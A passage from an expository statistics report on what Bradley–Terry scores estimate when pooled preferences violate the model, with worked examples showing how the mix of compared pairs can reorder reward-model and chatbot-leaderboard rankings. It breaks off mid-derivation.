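# What Bradley–Terry scores estimate when preferences do not fit the model, and how the choice of compared pairs changes the ranking

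## Bradley–Terry scores and the preferences they cannot represent

The Bradley–Terry model is a statistical model for paired comparisons. Judges choose between two candidates at a time, and fitting the model to their choices gives each candidate a single numerical score. The difference between two scores is meant to give the probability that one candidate beats the other. Statisticians have fitted the model to chess games, journal citations, wine tastings and animal behaviour. In artificial intelligence, its main uses are turning human judgments of chatbot answers into a training signal and ranking chatbots on public leaderboards.

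A single score per candidate can represent pairwise preferences exactly only if those preferences fit together in a particular way, and preferences pooled from many people often do not. The fitting procedure still returns scores, but the order of two candidates can then depend on how often people compared each pair and on which other candidates were included, even if nobody's opinion of the two has changed.

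### The model and its likelihood

Let the preference probability $p_{ij}$ be the share of the annotator population that prefers candidate $i$ to candidate $j$. Leaving ties aside, $p_{ji} = 1 - p_{ij}$. The model gives candidate $i$ a score $r_i$ and sets

$$p_{ij} = \sigma(r_i - r_j), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}.$$

Equal scores mean an even split. A lead of 1 means that 73% prefer the higher-scored candidate, a lead of 2 means 88%, and a lead of 3 means 95%. Only differences matter, because adding the same constant to every score changes none of these predictions. Software usually fixes the constant by convention, such as by making the scores sum to zero.

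Solving the formula for the score difference gives the form that is easiest to reason with:

$$\ln \frac{p_{ij}}{1 - p_{ij}} = r_i - r_j.$$

The left side is the log-odds of the pair. Under the Bradley–Terry model, then, log-odds and score differences are the same thing.

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the model in 1929 as a method for rating chess players (Glickman, in *Introductory note to 1928*, prefers the date 1928). Zermelo worked mostly on tournaments in which some pairs of players meet more often than others, so the problem of unequal comparison counts is as old as the model. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, after whom the model is named, derived the same formula in 1952, apparently without knowing of Zermelo's paper. They wrote it in terms of positive strengths, which are $e^{r_i}$ in this report's notation. *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?* quotes their advice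 to take logarithms before comparing candidates, because the logarithms lie on a linear scale.

Zermelo's method for finding the scores was maximum likelihood, which is still the standard one. If $n_{ij}$ counts the times an annotator preferred $i$ to $j$, the log-likelihood of a set of scores is

$$L(r) = \sum_{i \neq j} n_{ij} \ln \sigma(r_i - r_j),$$

and the fitted scores are those that make $L$ as large as possible. Each comparison adds one term to the sum. A pair that annotators judged a thousand times therefore adds a thousand terms, and a pair they judged ten times adds ten.

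That makes it useful to distinguish the preference probabilities $p_{ij}$, which describe the annotators, from the sampling weights $w_{ij}$, which are usually chosen by whoever collected the data. The weight $w_{ij}$ is the share of all comparisons that are between $i$ and $j$. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) bases its analysis on the same distinction, with one distribution for what people prefer within a pair and another for how often each pair is compared.

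The comparison graph records which weights are above zero. Its nodes are the candidates, and an edge joins two candidates if annotators compared them at least once. If the graph is disconnected, the data do not determine the scores of one piece relative to another. Even in a connected graph, a candidate that wins every comparison gets an infinite score, because raising its score always increases the likelihood. Lester Ford showed in 1957 that the scores are finite exactly when, for every division of the candidates into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other.

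### Two kinds of candidate

In a reward model, the candidates are responses to a prompt. Developers show annotators two responses to the same prompt, record which one they prefer, and train a neural network to output a score for any response; they then train a language model against those scores. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook treatment, calls the Bradley–Terry loss the most common objective for this purpose. For a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$ to a prompt $x$, the loss is

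$$-\ln \sigma\big(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)\big),$$

which is one term of the log-likelihood above with its sign reversed. The difference from chess is that the scores are not free parameters, one for each candidate. They all come from a single network, which has to produce scores for responses that no annotator has seen.

On a leaderboard, the candidates are the language models themselves. A user sees answers from two models to the same prompt and votes for one. The best-known such site is LMArena, now called Arena, which has published the software that fits Bradley–Terry scores to its votes. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that as of May 2026 its text, vision, search and document rankings came from a Bradley–Terry fit. The fit included extra terms to account for two biases in the votes, one of which was a preference for the answer on the left.

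Sampling weights on a leaderboard are rarely equal. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the site typically draws public models with uniform probability but may draw new or leading ones more often, and it reweights the votes when it computes scores. Reward-model datasets also have uneven weights, because their pairs come from whatever responses a language model happened to generate.

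### Log-odds have to add up

Score differences add along a chain. The gap between $i$ and $k$ is the gap between $i$ and $j$ plus the gap between $j$ and $k$, whatever $j$ is. Since log-odds equal score differences, the model requires

$$\ln \frac{p_{ij}}{p_{ji}} + \ln \frac{p_{jk}}{p_{kj}} = \ln \frac{p_{ik}}{p_{ki}}.$$

Suppose annotators prefer A to B at odds of 2 to 1, and B to C at odds of 3 to 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model these odds multiply, so annotators must prefer A to C at odds of 6 to 1, or about 86% of the time. If they actually prefer A to C 70% of the time, or 95%, no scores fit all three pairs.

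Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace this condition to the statistician I. J. Good, who proposed it in 1955 as a starting point from which to derive the model. They also give an equivalent version that needs no logarithms:

$$p_{ij}\,p_{jk}\,p_{ki} = p_{ik}\,p_{kj}\,p_{ji}.$$

If three independent annotators each judge a different pair from $i$, $j$ and $k$, their answers may form a cycle, with $i$ over $j$, $j$ over $k$ and $k$ over $i$, or the reverse cycle. The condition is that the two cycles are equally likely, so the model allows some circular answers, as long as they are noise with no preferred direction.

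Additivity is also sufficient, provided that no preference probability is exactly 0 or 1. If one candidate gets the score 0 and every other candidate gets its log-odds against that one, additivity guarantees that the score differences match the log-odds of all remaining pairs. When annotators have compared only some of the pairs, the log-odds need only sum to zero around every closed loop in the comparison graph, taken in one direction. A graph without loops imposes no requirement. For example, if annotators compared A with B and B with C but never A with C, some scores always fit perfectly, and nothing in the data indicates that the implied preference for A over C may be wrong.

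With $n$ candidates there are $n(n-1)/2$ preference probabilities, which can in principle take any values, but the Bradley–Terry scores supply only $n - 1$ free numbers, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. Three candidates have 3 probabilities and 2 free numbers, while a leaderboard of 100 models has 4,950 probabilities and 99 free numbers. Having so few parameters is the reason to use Bradley–Terry, since it allows predictions for pairs that nobody has compared. But it also means that the probabilities for a leaderboard of that size have to satisfy thousands of equations. When they do not, the Bradley–Terry model is misspecified, which means that no setting of the scores reproduces the true probabilities.

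### Two groups that each fit the model exactly

A preference probability of 0.6 can mean that every annotator would choose $i$ six times in ten, or that 60% of annotators always choose $i$ and 40% never do. If each person judges a pair only once, the two situations produce the same data. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that standard practice in reward modelling assumes something like the first, treating annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a shared judgment. They add that when people really disagree, fitting a reward model becomes a way of aggregating preferences, which is normally done with voting rules.

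Disagreement between people can break additivity even when each person's choices fit the model. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) studies the simplest case, with two types of user, each with its own Bradley–Terry scores. For example, suppose two groups of equal size score three candidates. In the first group, A scores 3 more than B, and B and C score the same. In the second, A and B score the same, and B scores 3 more than C.

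| Pair | Score difference, group 1 | Score difference, group 2 | Pooled preference probability | Pooled log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 3 | 0 | 0.726 | 0.98 |
| B over C | 0 | 3 | 0.726 | 0.98 |
| A over C | 3 | 3 | 0.953 | 3.00 |

The first two pooled log-odds sum to 1.95, and the third is 3.00. Someone who saw only the comparisons of A with B and of B with C would predict that 88% prefer A to C, but 95% do.

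The pooled preferences don't fit the model because pooling averages the groups' probabilities, while the model needs log-odds to add. Averaging the log-odds instead would give 1.5 for A over B and 1.5 for B over C, which sum to 3 as the model requires. But the average of the probabilities 0.953 and 0.5 is 0.726, whose log-odds are only 0.98. The logistic curve flattens near its ends, so a strong preference in one group moves the average less than its log-odds suggest. The log-odds for A over C don't shrink, because both groups have equally strong preferences between A and C. Something similar happens in nearly any population whose members differ in how far apart they place the candidates.

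We also cannot recover the two groups' score differences and relative size from these pooled probabilities. There are five unknowns (two score differences for each group, plus the groups' relative size) and only three pooled probabilities. Fang and colleagues report that when there are at least five candidates, the pooled probabilities for every pair do determine a two-group mixture, apart from exceptional parameter values.

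This failure is mild compared with those caused by other patterns of disagreement. Neither group ranks B above A or C above B, and scores in the order A, B, C miss the true probabilities by a few percentage points.

### Majorities that run in a circle

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three annotators, each of whom has a consistent ranking of three responses, X, Y and Z. The first ranks them X, Y, Z, the second Y, Z, X, and the third Z, X, Y. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X, so the combined preferences form a cycle in which each has probability 2/3. Voting theorists have known this pattern since the Marquis de Condorcet described it in the eighteenth century.

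No set of scores can match even the directions of these preferences, because X would have to score above Y, Y above Z, and Z above X. Each step around the loop adds $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ to the log-odds, so the total is 2.08, but the model requires zero. In the product version, a cycle in the majority direction has probability 8/27 and a cycle in the opposite direction has probability 1/27.

Cycles can also arise when everyone agrees on the quality of every answer. Munos and colleagues also adapt a classical dice puzzle that applies directly to leaderboards. Suppose answers are rated on a scale from 1 to 9, and each language model's answers vary in quality. One model produces answers of quality 2, 4 or 9 with equal probability, another 1, 6 or 8, and a third 3, 5 or 7. The first model beats the second in 5 of 9 matchups, the second beats the third in 5 of 9, and the third beats the first in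 5 of 9, so no single scale can represent the preferences between the models, even though one scale ranks all their answers.

Individual people may also have intransitive preferences, a possibility psychologists have studied since at least Amos Tversky's 1969 experiments. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* lists intransitivity in complex judgments as one reason human preferences do not strictly justify a single scalar reward. Whether individuals are intransitive matters less for pooled data, because combining the preferences of consistent individuals can also produce a cycle.

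### A case without a cycle

Most problems with Bradley–Terry rankings can arise without a cycle in the preferences. For example, 100 annotators might each rank three candidates and always answer according to their ranking.

| Ranking, best first | Annotators |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 45 |
| A, C, B | 10 |
| B, A, C | 5 |
| B, C, A | 40 |

Adding up the rows gives the preference probabilities. A ranks above B in the first two rows (55 annotators) and above C in the first three (60). B ranks above C in every row except the second (90).

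| Pair | Preference probability | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| A over C | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| B over C | 0.90 | 2.20 |

A majority prefers A to each of the others, which makes A the Condorcet winner. A majority also prefers B to C, so the winners of each pair, taken alone, give a consistent ranking of A, then B, then C.

The Bradley–Terry model requires log-odds to be additive. Here the log-odds of A over B and of B over C sum to 2.40, but the log-odds of A over C are only 0.41. If they were additive, 92% of annotators would prefer A to C, but only 60% do. The gap arises because 40 annotators rank A last, although 55 rank it first. By comparison, 45 rank B first and only 10 rank it last.

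Replacing the logistic curve with another one would not help. In any model where the probability of winning rises with the score difference, a candidate with a higher score does at least as well against every opponent as one with a lower score. This condition is called strong stochastic transitivity, and the two-group example above satisfies it. It fails when A beats B, but B beats C by 90 to 10 and A beats C by only 60 to 40. Scores that put A above B cannot reproduce B's larger margin over C, and scores that put B above A contradict A's win over B.

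## What maximum likelihood estimates when no scores are right

No scores fit the preferences of the 100 annotators, but maximum likelihood still returns some. If annotators compare the three pairs equally often, it puts B first, even though A is the Condorcet winner. Collecting more comparisons doesn't change this, so sampling noise doesn't explain it. The fitted scores give the predictions closest to the true preference probabilities, as measured by the likelihood.

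### From average loss to distance

Divide the log-likelihood by the total number of comparisons $N$ and reverse its sign, and the result is the average loss per comparison. Write $\sigma_{ij}$ for $\sigma(r_i - r_j)$, the predicted probability that an annotator prefers $i$ to $j$. As $N$ grows, the fraction $n_{ij}/N$ approaches $w_{ij}\,p_{ij}$, because a share $w_{ij}$ of the comparisons is between $i$ and $j$, and $i$ wins a share $p_{ij}$ of those. With unlimited data the average loss is therefore

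$$\ell(r) = \sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\Big[-p_{ij}\ln \sigma_{ij} - (1-p_{ij})\ln(1-\sigma_{ij})\Big].$$

The bracket is the average loss on a single pair, known as the cross-entropy. For a given $p_{ij}$ it is smallest when the prediction is exactly right, $\sigma_{ij} = p_{ij}$. Its value there is the entropy of the pair,

$$H(p) = -p \ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p),$$

which is zero if annotators are unanimous and reaches its maximum of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ if they split evenly. Whatever loss remains above the entropy comes from predicting the wrong probability. For a true probability $p$ and a prediction $s$, that excess is

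$$D(p \,\|\, s) = p \ln\frac{p}{s} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-s}.$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from $p$ to $s$. Splitting each bracket into these two parts gives

$$\ell(r) = \underbrace{\sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\,H(p_{ij})}_{\text{does not depend on the scores}} + \sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\,D(p_{ij}\,\|\,\sigma_{ij}).$$

The scores appear only in the second sum, so minimizing the loss means minimizing the weighted average divergence between the true preference probabilities and the predicted ones. If some scores make every divergence zero, they minimize the loss. Otherwise, the fitted scores balance errors on some pairs against errors on others, and the sampling weights determine how much each pair's error counts.

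The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when $s = p$. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats. Swapping the two probabilities changes the divergence, so it is not a distance in the usual sense. For example, $D(0.9\,\|\,0.5)$ is 0.37 nats, but $D(0.5\,\|\,0.9)$ is 0.51. Errors of the same size can also give different divergences. Predicting 50% when the truth is 60% gives 0.020 nats, while predicting 80% when the truth is 90% gives 0.037. If the prediction is exactly 0 or 1 and even a few annotators disagree with it, the divergence is infinite.

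The larger the divergence, the fewer comparisons it takes to detect the error. If the divergence is 0.03 nats, then after 100 comparisons of the pair, the log-likelihood of the wrong probability is on average 3 lower than that of the true one. A difference of 3 means that the observed votes are about 20 times as likely under the true probability as under the wrong one.

The loss alone doesn't show how much of it is misfit. For the 100 annotators with equal weights, the average entropy is 0.562 nats and the smallest achievable average divergence is 0.039, so the best Bradley–Terry fit has a loss of 0.601. A model that fit perfectly could have the same loss if the annotators were slightly more divided.

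### The general theory

The decomposition is a special case of a standard result about maximum likelihood, usually cited to Halbert White's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (Econometrica, 1982). White showed that when the model is wrong, the estimator still converges to a well-defined limit, which may or may not give the right value for the quantities of interest. Stanford's lecture notes *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) give a short version. Suppose the data come from a distribution outside the model, and exactly one member of the model has the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from that distribution. Then, under regularity conditions, the estimate converges to that member as the sample grows. The notes call this member the "KL-projection", and we use "projection" in the same sense for the member of the Bradley–Terry family with the smallest divergence from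 the true distribution.

The statistician Cosma Shalizi, reviewing White's later monograph on the subject, describes this as a weaker kind of consistency, in which one asks only that the estimator approach the best available approximation. For a ranking, that is a large concession. In the running example, the limit correctly puts C last and gets the majority between A and B wrong. Larger samples make both conclusions look firmer. (White also showed that the standard significance tests are invalid under misspecification, so the usual standard errors need replacing as well.)

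Pukdee and colleagues prove the version for preference learning, where the candidates are responses $y$ and $y'$ to a prompt $x$. Their Theorem 5.2 writes the Bradley–Terry loss as

$$\mathcal{L} = C + Z\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,\{y,y'\})}\Big[D\big(p(y \succ y' \mid x)\;\big\|\;\sigma(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))\big)\Big],$$

where $p(y \succ y' \mid x)$ is the true preference probability and $C$ does not depend on the scores. The expectation runs over what they call the comparison distribution, which is $w_{ij}$ extended to cover prompts. The factor $Z$ is the share of comparisons between two different responses, since comparing a response with itself always costs $\ln 2$. Their proof also follows the route above: group the two possible outcomes of each pair, recognize the cross-entropy, and split off the entropy.

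They conclude that if some scores reproduce all the preferences, and the network can express them, minimizing the loss recovers the right probability for essentially every pair the comparison distribution covers. The theorem does not directly guarantee anything about pairs that never appear. The theorem also implies a second source of misfit in reward models. The fit is a projection onto the score functions the network can produce, so a network that is too restricted will miss the true probabilities even if they satisfy additivity.

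Data can also fit the model by construction. Pukdee and colleagues show that a Bradley–Terry model fits exactly if, for each prompt, the collector draws the preferred response from one distribution $p_+$ and the rejected response independently from another distribution $p_-$. The score is then $\ln\big(p_+(y \mid x)/p_-(y \mid x)\big)$. A developer can do this by pairing outputs from a "good" generator with outputs from a "bad" one. The scores then measure how much more likely the good generator is to produce a response than the bad one, which may not match what people would prefer.

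The sampling weights can affect the scores when the Bradley–Terry model does not fit, even though the model describes only who wins a comparison once someone has chosen the pair. In regression terms, the pair is the input and the vote is the response. Statisticians often treat the distribution of the inputs as irrelevant to the relationship they are estimating, but Buja, Berk and colleagues (2016) argue in *Models as Approximations — Part II* that this holds only when the model is adequate. They therefore define a regression quantity as well specified, for given response probabilities, if its value does not depend on the distribution of the inputs. Otherwise it is a compromise between the values that fit different inputs, and the input distribution determines how much each value counts.

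Buja and colleagues also distinguish whether a quantity is defined from whether it is meaningful. Under misspecification, a Bradley–Terry score is still a well-defined function of the preference probabilities and the weights. Because it depends on the weights, it isn't a property of the candidates and annotators alone, so anyone who collects the pairs in different proportions may be estimating something else.

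### When there is exactly one solution

If the projection exists and the comparison graph is connected, its scores are unique up to a shared constant. The second derivative of a pair's loss with respect to its score difference is $\sigma_{ij}(1-\sigma_{ij})$, which is always positive, so the loss curves upward whenever the difference of a compared pair changes. In a connected graph, all those differences stay the same only if every score changes by the same amount. If two solutions differed in any other way, a point between them would have a lower loss than either, which is impossible because both minimize the loss. Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, uses this argument to prove that the standard fitting algorithm reaches the same answer from any starting point.

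Finite maximum likelihood scores exist only under Ford's condition, which requires every group of candidates to have lost at least once to a candidate outside the group. One loss is enough to keep a group's scores finite, because the penalty for that loss grows without limit as the group's scores rise relative to the outsider's.

Bong and Rinaldo (2022), in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, give an equivalent condition that a computer can easily check. A chain of wins must lead from each candidate to every other, with the first beating a second, the second beating a third, and so on. With unlimited data, the condition holds if the comparison graph is connected and both candidates in every compared pair have some chance of winning, because each pair eventually produces wins in both directions. With finite data, the condition can fail even when the Bradley–Terry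 model is true, and failure is more likely when the comparison graph has a bottleneck or the compared candidates are badly mismatched. Bong and Rinaldo show that if the number of comparisons meets a requirement that accounts for both problems, the probability of failure is at most $2/\sqrt{d}$ for $d$ candidates, which is still 20% for a leaderboard of 100.

When no finite scores maximize the likelihood, a fitting routine will typically run to its iteration limit. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, recommend finding the problem pairs before fitting. If chains of wins connect two candidates in both directions, their fitted probability lies strictly between 0 and 1. If a chain runs in only one direction, the candidate at its head has a fitted probability of 1 of beating the other. If there is no chain in either direction,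 the data do not determine the probability. One can then set aside the comparisons with a fitted probability of 0 or 1 and estimate finite scores from the rest. A common alternative is to penalize large scores, which makes every score finite, but the strength of the penalty then sets the size of any gap that the data do not determine.

### Matched wins

At the minimum, a small change in any score leaves the loss unchanged. Differentiating a pair's loss with respect to $r_i - r_j$ gives $\sigma_{ij} - p_{ij}$, the predicted probability minus the true one. Adding up the pairs that involve candidate $i$ and setting the total to zero gives

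$$\sum_{j} w_{ij}\,p_{ij} = \sum_{j} w_{ij}\,\sigma_{ij} \qquad \text{for every } i.$$

The left side is the share of all comparisons that $i$ wins, and the right side is the share the model predicts $i$ wins. The fit therefore reproduces every candidate's total number of wins exactly, even if its predicted win rate is wrong for every individual pair.

The same equation holds for any finite dataset with a finite fit if counts replace the probabilities. Butler and Whelan credit it to Stephen Fienberg in 1979, and they show that adding terms to the model makes the fit match additional totals in the data. For example, a model with a term for the advantage of being shown first also reproduces the total number of wins by first-shown candidates. Arena uses a term of this kind to correct for a preference for the left-hand answer.

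Zermelo's iterative algorithm, which Hunter analyses, makes the dependence on win totals visible. If $W_i$ is the number of comparisons that $i$ has won and $N_{ij}$ is the number of comparisons between $i$ and $j$, each step replaces the strength of every candidate by

$$e^{r_i} \;\leftarrow\; \frac{W_i}{\sum_{j} N_{ij}/(e^{r_i}+e^{r_j})}.$$

The scores stop changing when each candidate's predicted wins equal its actual wins. Outcomes enter the formula only through $W_i$, candidate $i$'s total wins, so whom a candidate beat does not affect the fit as long as the win totals and the schedule of comparisons stay the same.

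Hamilton and colleagues illustrate the point with a cycle of results. If one win of $k$ over $l$, one of $l$ over $m$ and one of $m$ over $k$ are all reversed, each candidate loses one win and gains another, so the win totals and the scores don't change. Conversely, Hans Bühlmann and Peter Huber derived the Bradley–Terry model in 1963 from the requirement that win totals contain all the information in the data about the candidates' strengths. Ignoring the rest of the data is efficient if the model is true, but that is also where any evidence against the model lies.

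A reward model usually has no separate score for each response, so fitting it doesn't match predicted wins to observed wins for each response. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of measured features, such as length or number of citations. At the minimum, if you multiply each error $w_{ij}(p_{ij}-\sigma_{ij})$ by the difference between the two responses in any one feature, the products sum to zero over all pairs. The fit therefore gets the overall association between length and winning right, but may predict too many wins for one long response and too few for another. The same condition holds for a neural network, with the gradient of the score in place of the features.

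### Errors that run around loops

Moving everything to one side, the matched-wins equation becomes

$$\sum_j e_{ij} = 0, \qquad e_{ij} = w_{ij}(p_{ij} - \sigma_{ij}).$$

The quantity $e_{ij}$ is the weighted residual of the pair. It is positive if $i$ beats $j$ more often than the model predicts, and $e_{ji} = -e_{ij}$. The equation has the same form as Kirchhoff's current law, under which the current into a junction equals the current out. A candidate that does better than predicted against some opponents must do correspondingly worse than predicted against others, so the residuals can only circulate around closed loops in the comparison graph.

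If the graph has no loops, every residual must be zero and the fit is perfect, as additivity implied. With three candidates there is only one loop, so all three weighted residuals must have the same size. A leaderboard of 100 models with every pair compared has 4,851 independent loops, so the fitted scores can mispredict many pairs and still match every model's win total.

### The running example with equal weights

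These facts reduce the example of the 100 annotators to one unknown. Give each pair a weight of 1/3. Going around the loop from A to B to C and back to A, the true probabilities are 0.55, 0.90 and 0.40. Because the weights are equal, the fit must lower (or raise) all three by the same amount $e$. The fitted log-odds also have to sum to zero around the loop:

$$\ln\frac{0.55-e}{0.45+e} + \ln\frac{0.90-e}{0.10+e} + \ln\frac{0.40-e}{0.60+e} = 0.$$

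The solution is $e \approx 0.123$. It puts B above A by 0.29 and A above C by 0.96.

| Pair | True probability | Fitted probability | Fitted minus true | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B over A | 0.45 | 0.573 | +0.123 | 0.030 |
| A over C | 0.60 | 0.723 | +0.123 | 0.035 |
| B over C | 0.90 | 0.777 | −0.123 | 0.052 |

Every prediction is off by about 12 percentage points, and the one for B over A is on the wrong side of 50%. But each item's win probabilities against the other two add up to the same total in the data and in the fit: 1.15 wins per round of three comparisons for A, 1.35 for B and 0.50 for C.

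The win totals also explain why B has to come first. If A had the higher score, the model would predict at least as many wins for A as for B, because a higher-scored candidate does at least as well against every opponent, but B has more wins. So when annotators compare every pair equally often, the Bradley–Terry order always matches the order of the win totals. With unequal weights, the two orders can differ.

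The divergences also show that matching the majority between A and B would lose more accuracy on the comparisons with C than it would gain on that pair. Because the loss is convex, the best fit that does not put B above A is the one where they tie. That fit predicts 50% for A over B and 75% for each of them over C. It lowers the divergence for A and B from 0.030 to 0.005, but raises the other two from 0.035 to 0.054 and from 0.052 to 0.072, so the average rises from 0.039 to 0.044.

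The annotators' preferences can change without changing the fitted scores. Suppose 60% of them preferred A to B, 95% preferred B to C, and 55% preferred A to C. Each percentage differs from the original by five points, in the direction that strengthens the loop, but the win totals are still 1.15, 1.35 and 0.50. The fit would therefore give exactly the same scores, with B above A by 0.29, even though A's majority over B had grown from 55% to 60%.

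### Least squares on the log-odds

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is not the only way to measure closeness. Since the Bradley–Terry model says that log-odds are score differences, another natural approach is to compute the log-odds of every pair and fit scores $s_i$ to them by least squares:

$$\min_s \;\sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\left(\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{p_{ji}} - (s_i - s_j)\right)^2.$$

*Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) develops this method, now known as HodgeRank. The method accepts several pairwise measures as input, including log-odds. If every pair has the same weight, a candidate's score is the sum of its log-odds against all the others, divided by the number of candidates. In the running example, that gives 0.20 for A, 0.67 for B and −0.87 for C. B now leads A by 0.46 instead of 0.29, and the predictions are 61% for B over A, 74% for A over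 C and 82% for B over C.

Jiang and colleagues prove that the weighted residuals of the least-squares fit also sum to zero at every candidate, but these residuals are in log-odds, while those under maximum likelihood are in probabilities. In the example, the log-odds around the loop sum to 1.99 instead of zero, and least squares spreads the excess evenly, 0.66 to each pair. For larger comparison graphs, Jiang and colleagues split the residuals into a part that comes from inconsistent triangles and a part that appears only around longer loops. The second part is zero if annotators have compared every pair, so checking all the triangles is then enough to find any inconsistency.

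The two fits differ because they price the same error differently. For small errors, the divergence is approximately

$$D \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,p(1-p) \times (\text{error in log-odds})^2.$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 for an even pair and close to that for a nearly even one, but only 0.09 for B and C, where B wins 90% of comparisons. Maximum likelihood therefore gives less weight to log-odds errors on lopsided pairs, while least squares weights them equally on all pairs. B's lopsided win over C has more influence on the least-squares fit, which raises B's score further.

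Both methods give the same order here, but they can disagree on the same preferences and weights because they measure distance differently. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer A to B, 80% prefer A to C, and 98% prefer B to C, again with equal weights. A has 1.40 wins per round and B has 1.38, so maximum likelihood puts A first, with a score 0.03 higher than B's. Least squares puts B first by 0.56, because the log-odds for 98% are 3.89 and dominate the average.

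Jiang and colleagues also consider minimizing absolute errors instead of squared errors, which makes the fit less sensitive to a few extreme values. On the original example, with equal weights, this doesn't determine the order, because the total error is the same however the excess of 1.99 is divided among the three pairs, as long as no pair gets a negative share. Some of these divisions put A first, and others put B first.

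Maximum likelihood and least squares recover the same scores when the Bradley–Terry model holds, so the choice between them matters only when the model does not hold. In *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026) use the least-squares projection as one possible definition of a leaderboard score. They weight every pair equally, however often users compared it, and compute the projection separately for each prompt before averaging over prompts. Their target is therefore a fixed function of the preference probabilities, and the mix of pairs in the data affects only the precision of the estimate.

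Least squares, however, needs a usable estimate of every preference probability it includes. If annotators compared a pair five times and chose the same candidate each time, the observed log-odds are infinite. Even with plenty of data, the log-odds for 98% and 99% differ by 0.70, so a one-point error on a lopsided pair can shift the scores more than a ten-point error on an even one. Frauen and colleagues address this by estimating the probabilities with a machine-learning model and correcting for its bias. Maximum likelihood avoids the problem because it never computes a pair's log-odds separately, and five one-sided votes add five terms to the loss.

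## How comparing some pairs more often reorders the candidates

If the Bradley–Terry model held exactly, the choice of pairs would affect only the precision of the scores. According to Pukdee and colleagues, how fast the scores become accurate in that case depends on how lopsided the preferences are within the compared pairs and how well the comparisons connect the responses. When preferences do not fit the model, the choice of pairs can also change the order of the candidates, even with unlimited data.

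When the same 100 annotators compare all three pairs equally often, B scores 0.29 above A, although 55 of them prefer A to B. If the collector asks for more comparisons of A with B, while keeping the numbers of A–C and B–C comparisons equal to each other, the annotators' answers don't change, but the model's errors on A–B count for more in the fit. With enough extra A–B comparisons, A's score reaches B's.

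The condition that predicted wins match actual wins gives that point. If A and B have the same score, the model predicts 50% for A over B and one common probability for each of them over C. Since A–C and B–C have equal weight, the common probability has to be 75%, halfway between the true 60% and 90%, or C's wins would not match. A then does 5 points better than predicted against B and 15 points worse than predicted against C, and the two errors cancel when

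$$w_{AB}(0.55 - 0.50) = w_{AC}(0.75 - 0.60).$$

So A and B tie when annotators compare them three times as often as each of the other two pairs. A and B then get 60% of all comparisons, and each pair involving C gets 20%. If A and B are compared more often than that, A leads.

| Comparisons of A–B for each one of A–C and of B–C | A's lead, maximum likelihood | A's lead, least squares |
|---|---|---|
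| 1 | −0.29 | −0.46 |
| 2 | −0.08 | −0.20 |
| 3 | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| 4 | 0.05 | −0.02 |
| 5 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.11 |

Least squares on the log-odds produces a tie at a higher ratio, about 4.5, because it gives more influence to B's lopsided win over C. At a ratio of 4, two standard methods therefore rank different candidates first using the same comparisons.

A's lead never exceeds 0.20, the true log-odds of A over B, no matter how many comparisons of A with B the collector adds. The extra comparisons also don't remove the misfit. At a ratio of 10, the prediction for A over B is off by less than 2 points, but the predictions for A over C and B over C are each off by 16. *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (Nath, Jung and colleagues, 2024) describes the same effect in reward models: if most of the data compares two responses, the model may score those two accurately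 but misplace a third response.

### A cycle can produce any ranking

Unlike the running example, a pure cycle has no Condorcet winner for the weights to reveal or hide. Suppose 60% prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A. With equal weights, the three candidates tie, as the symmetry suggests.

Now suppose 40% of the comparisons are between A and B, 40% between B and C, and 20% between C and A. In a single loop, each pair's error multiplied by its share of the comparisons has the same size, so a pair compared half as often has twice the error. The fit is off by 7.5 percentage points on the two common pairs and by 15 on the rare one. It predicts 52.5% for A over B, 52.5% for B over C, and 45% for C over A. It therefore preserves the first two majorities and reverses the third, ranking the candidates A, B, C with score gaps of about 0.1.

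Any of the three can come first. To put a candidate on top, one only has to undersample the pair that it loses.

| Share of A–B | Share of B–C | Share of C–A | Fitted order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | three-way tie |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | A, B, C |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | B, C, A |
| 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 | C, A, B |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | A, C, B |

The ranking in the last row reverses two majorities instead of one. Rotating that row's weights among the pairs gives the two remaining orders, so each of the six possible rankings is the maximum likelihood ranking of the same preferences for some choice of weights. None of the weights is extreme, and a site that chose its pairs for convenience could easily end up with any of them.

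### How far a little extra weight moves the scores

For larger sets of candidates it helps to know which pairs matter most, without refitting for every possible change. Calculus gives the answer for small changes. At the fitted scores the gradient of the loss is zero. Adding a little weight $dw$ to the pair $(i, j)$ upsets that balance, and the scores move until the gradient is zero again. Write $\mathbf{e}_i$ for the vector with a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. The movement is

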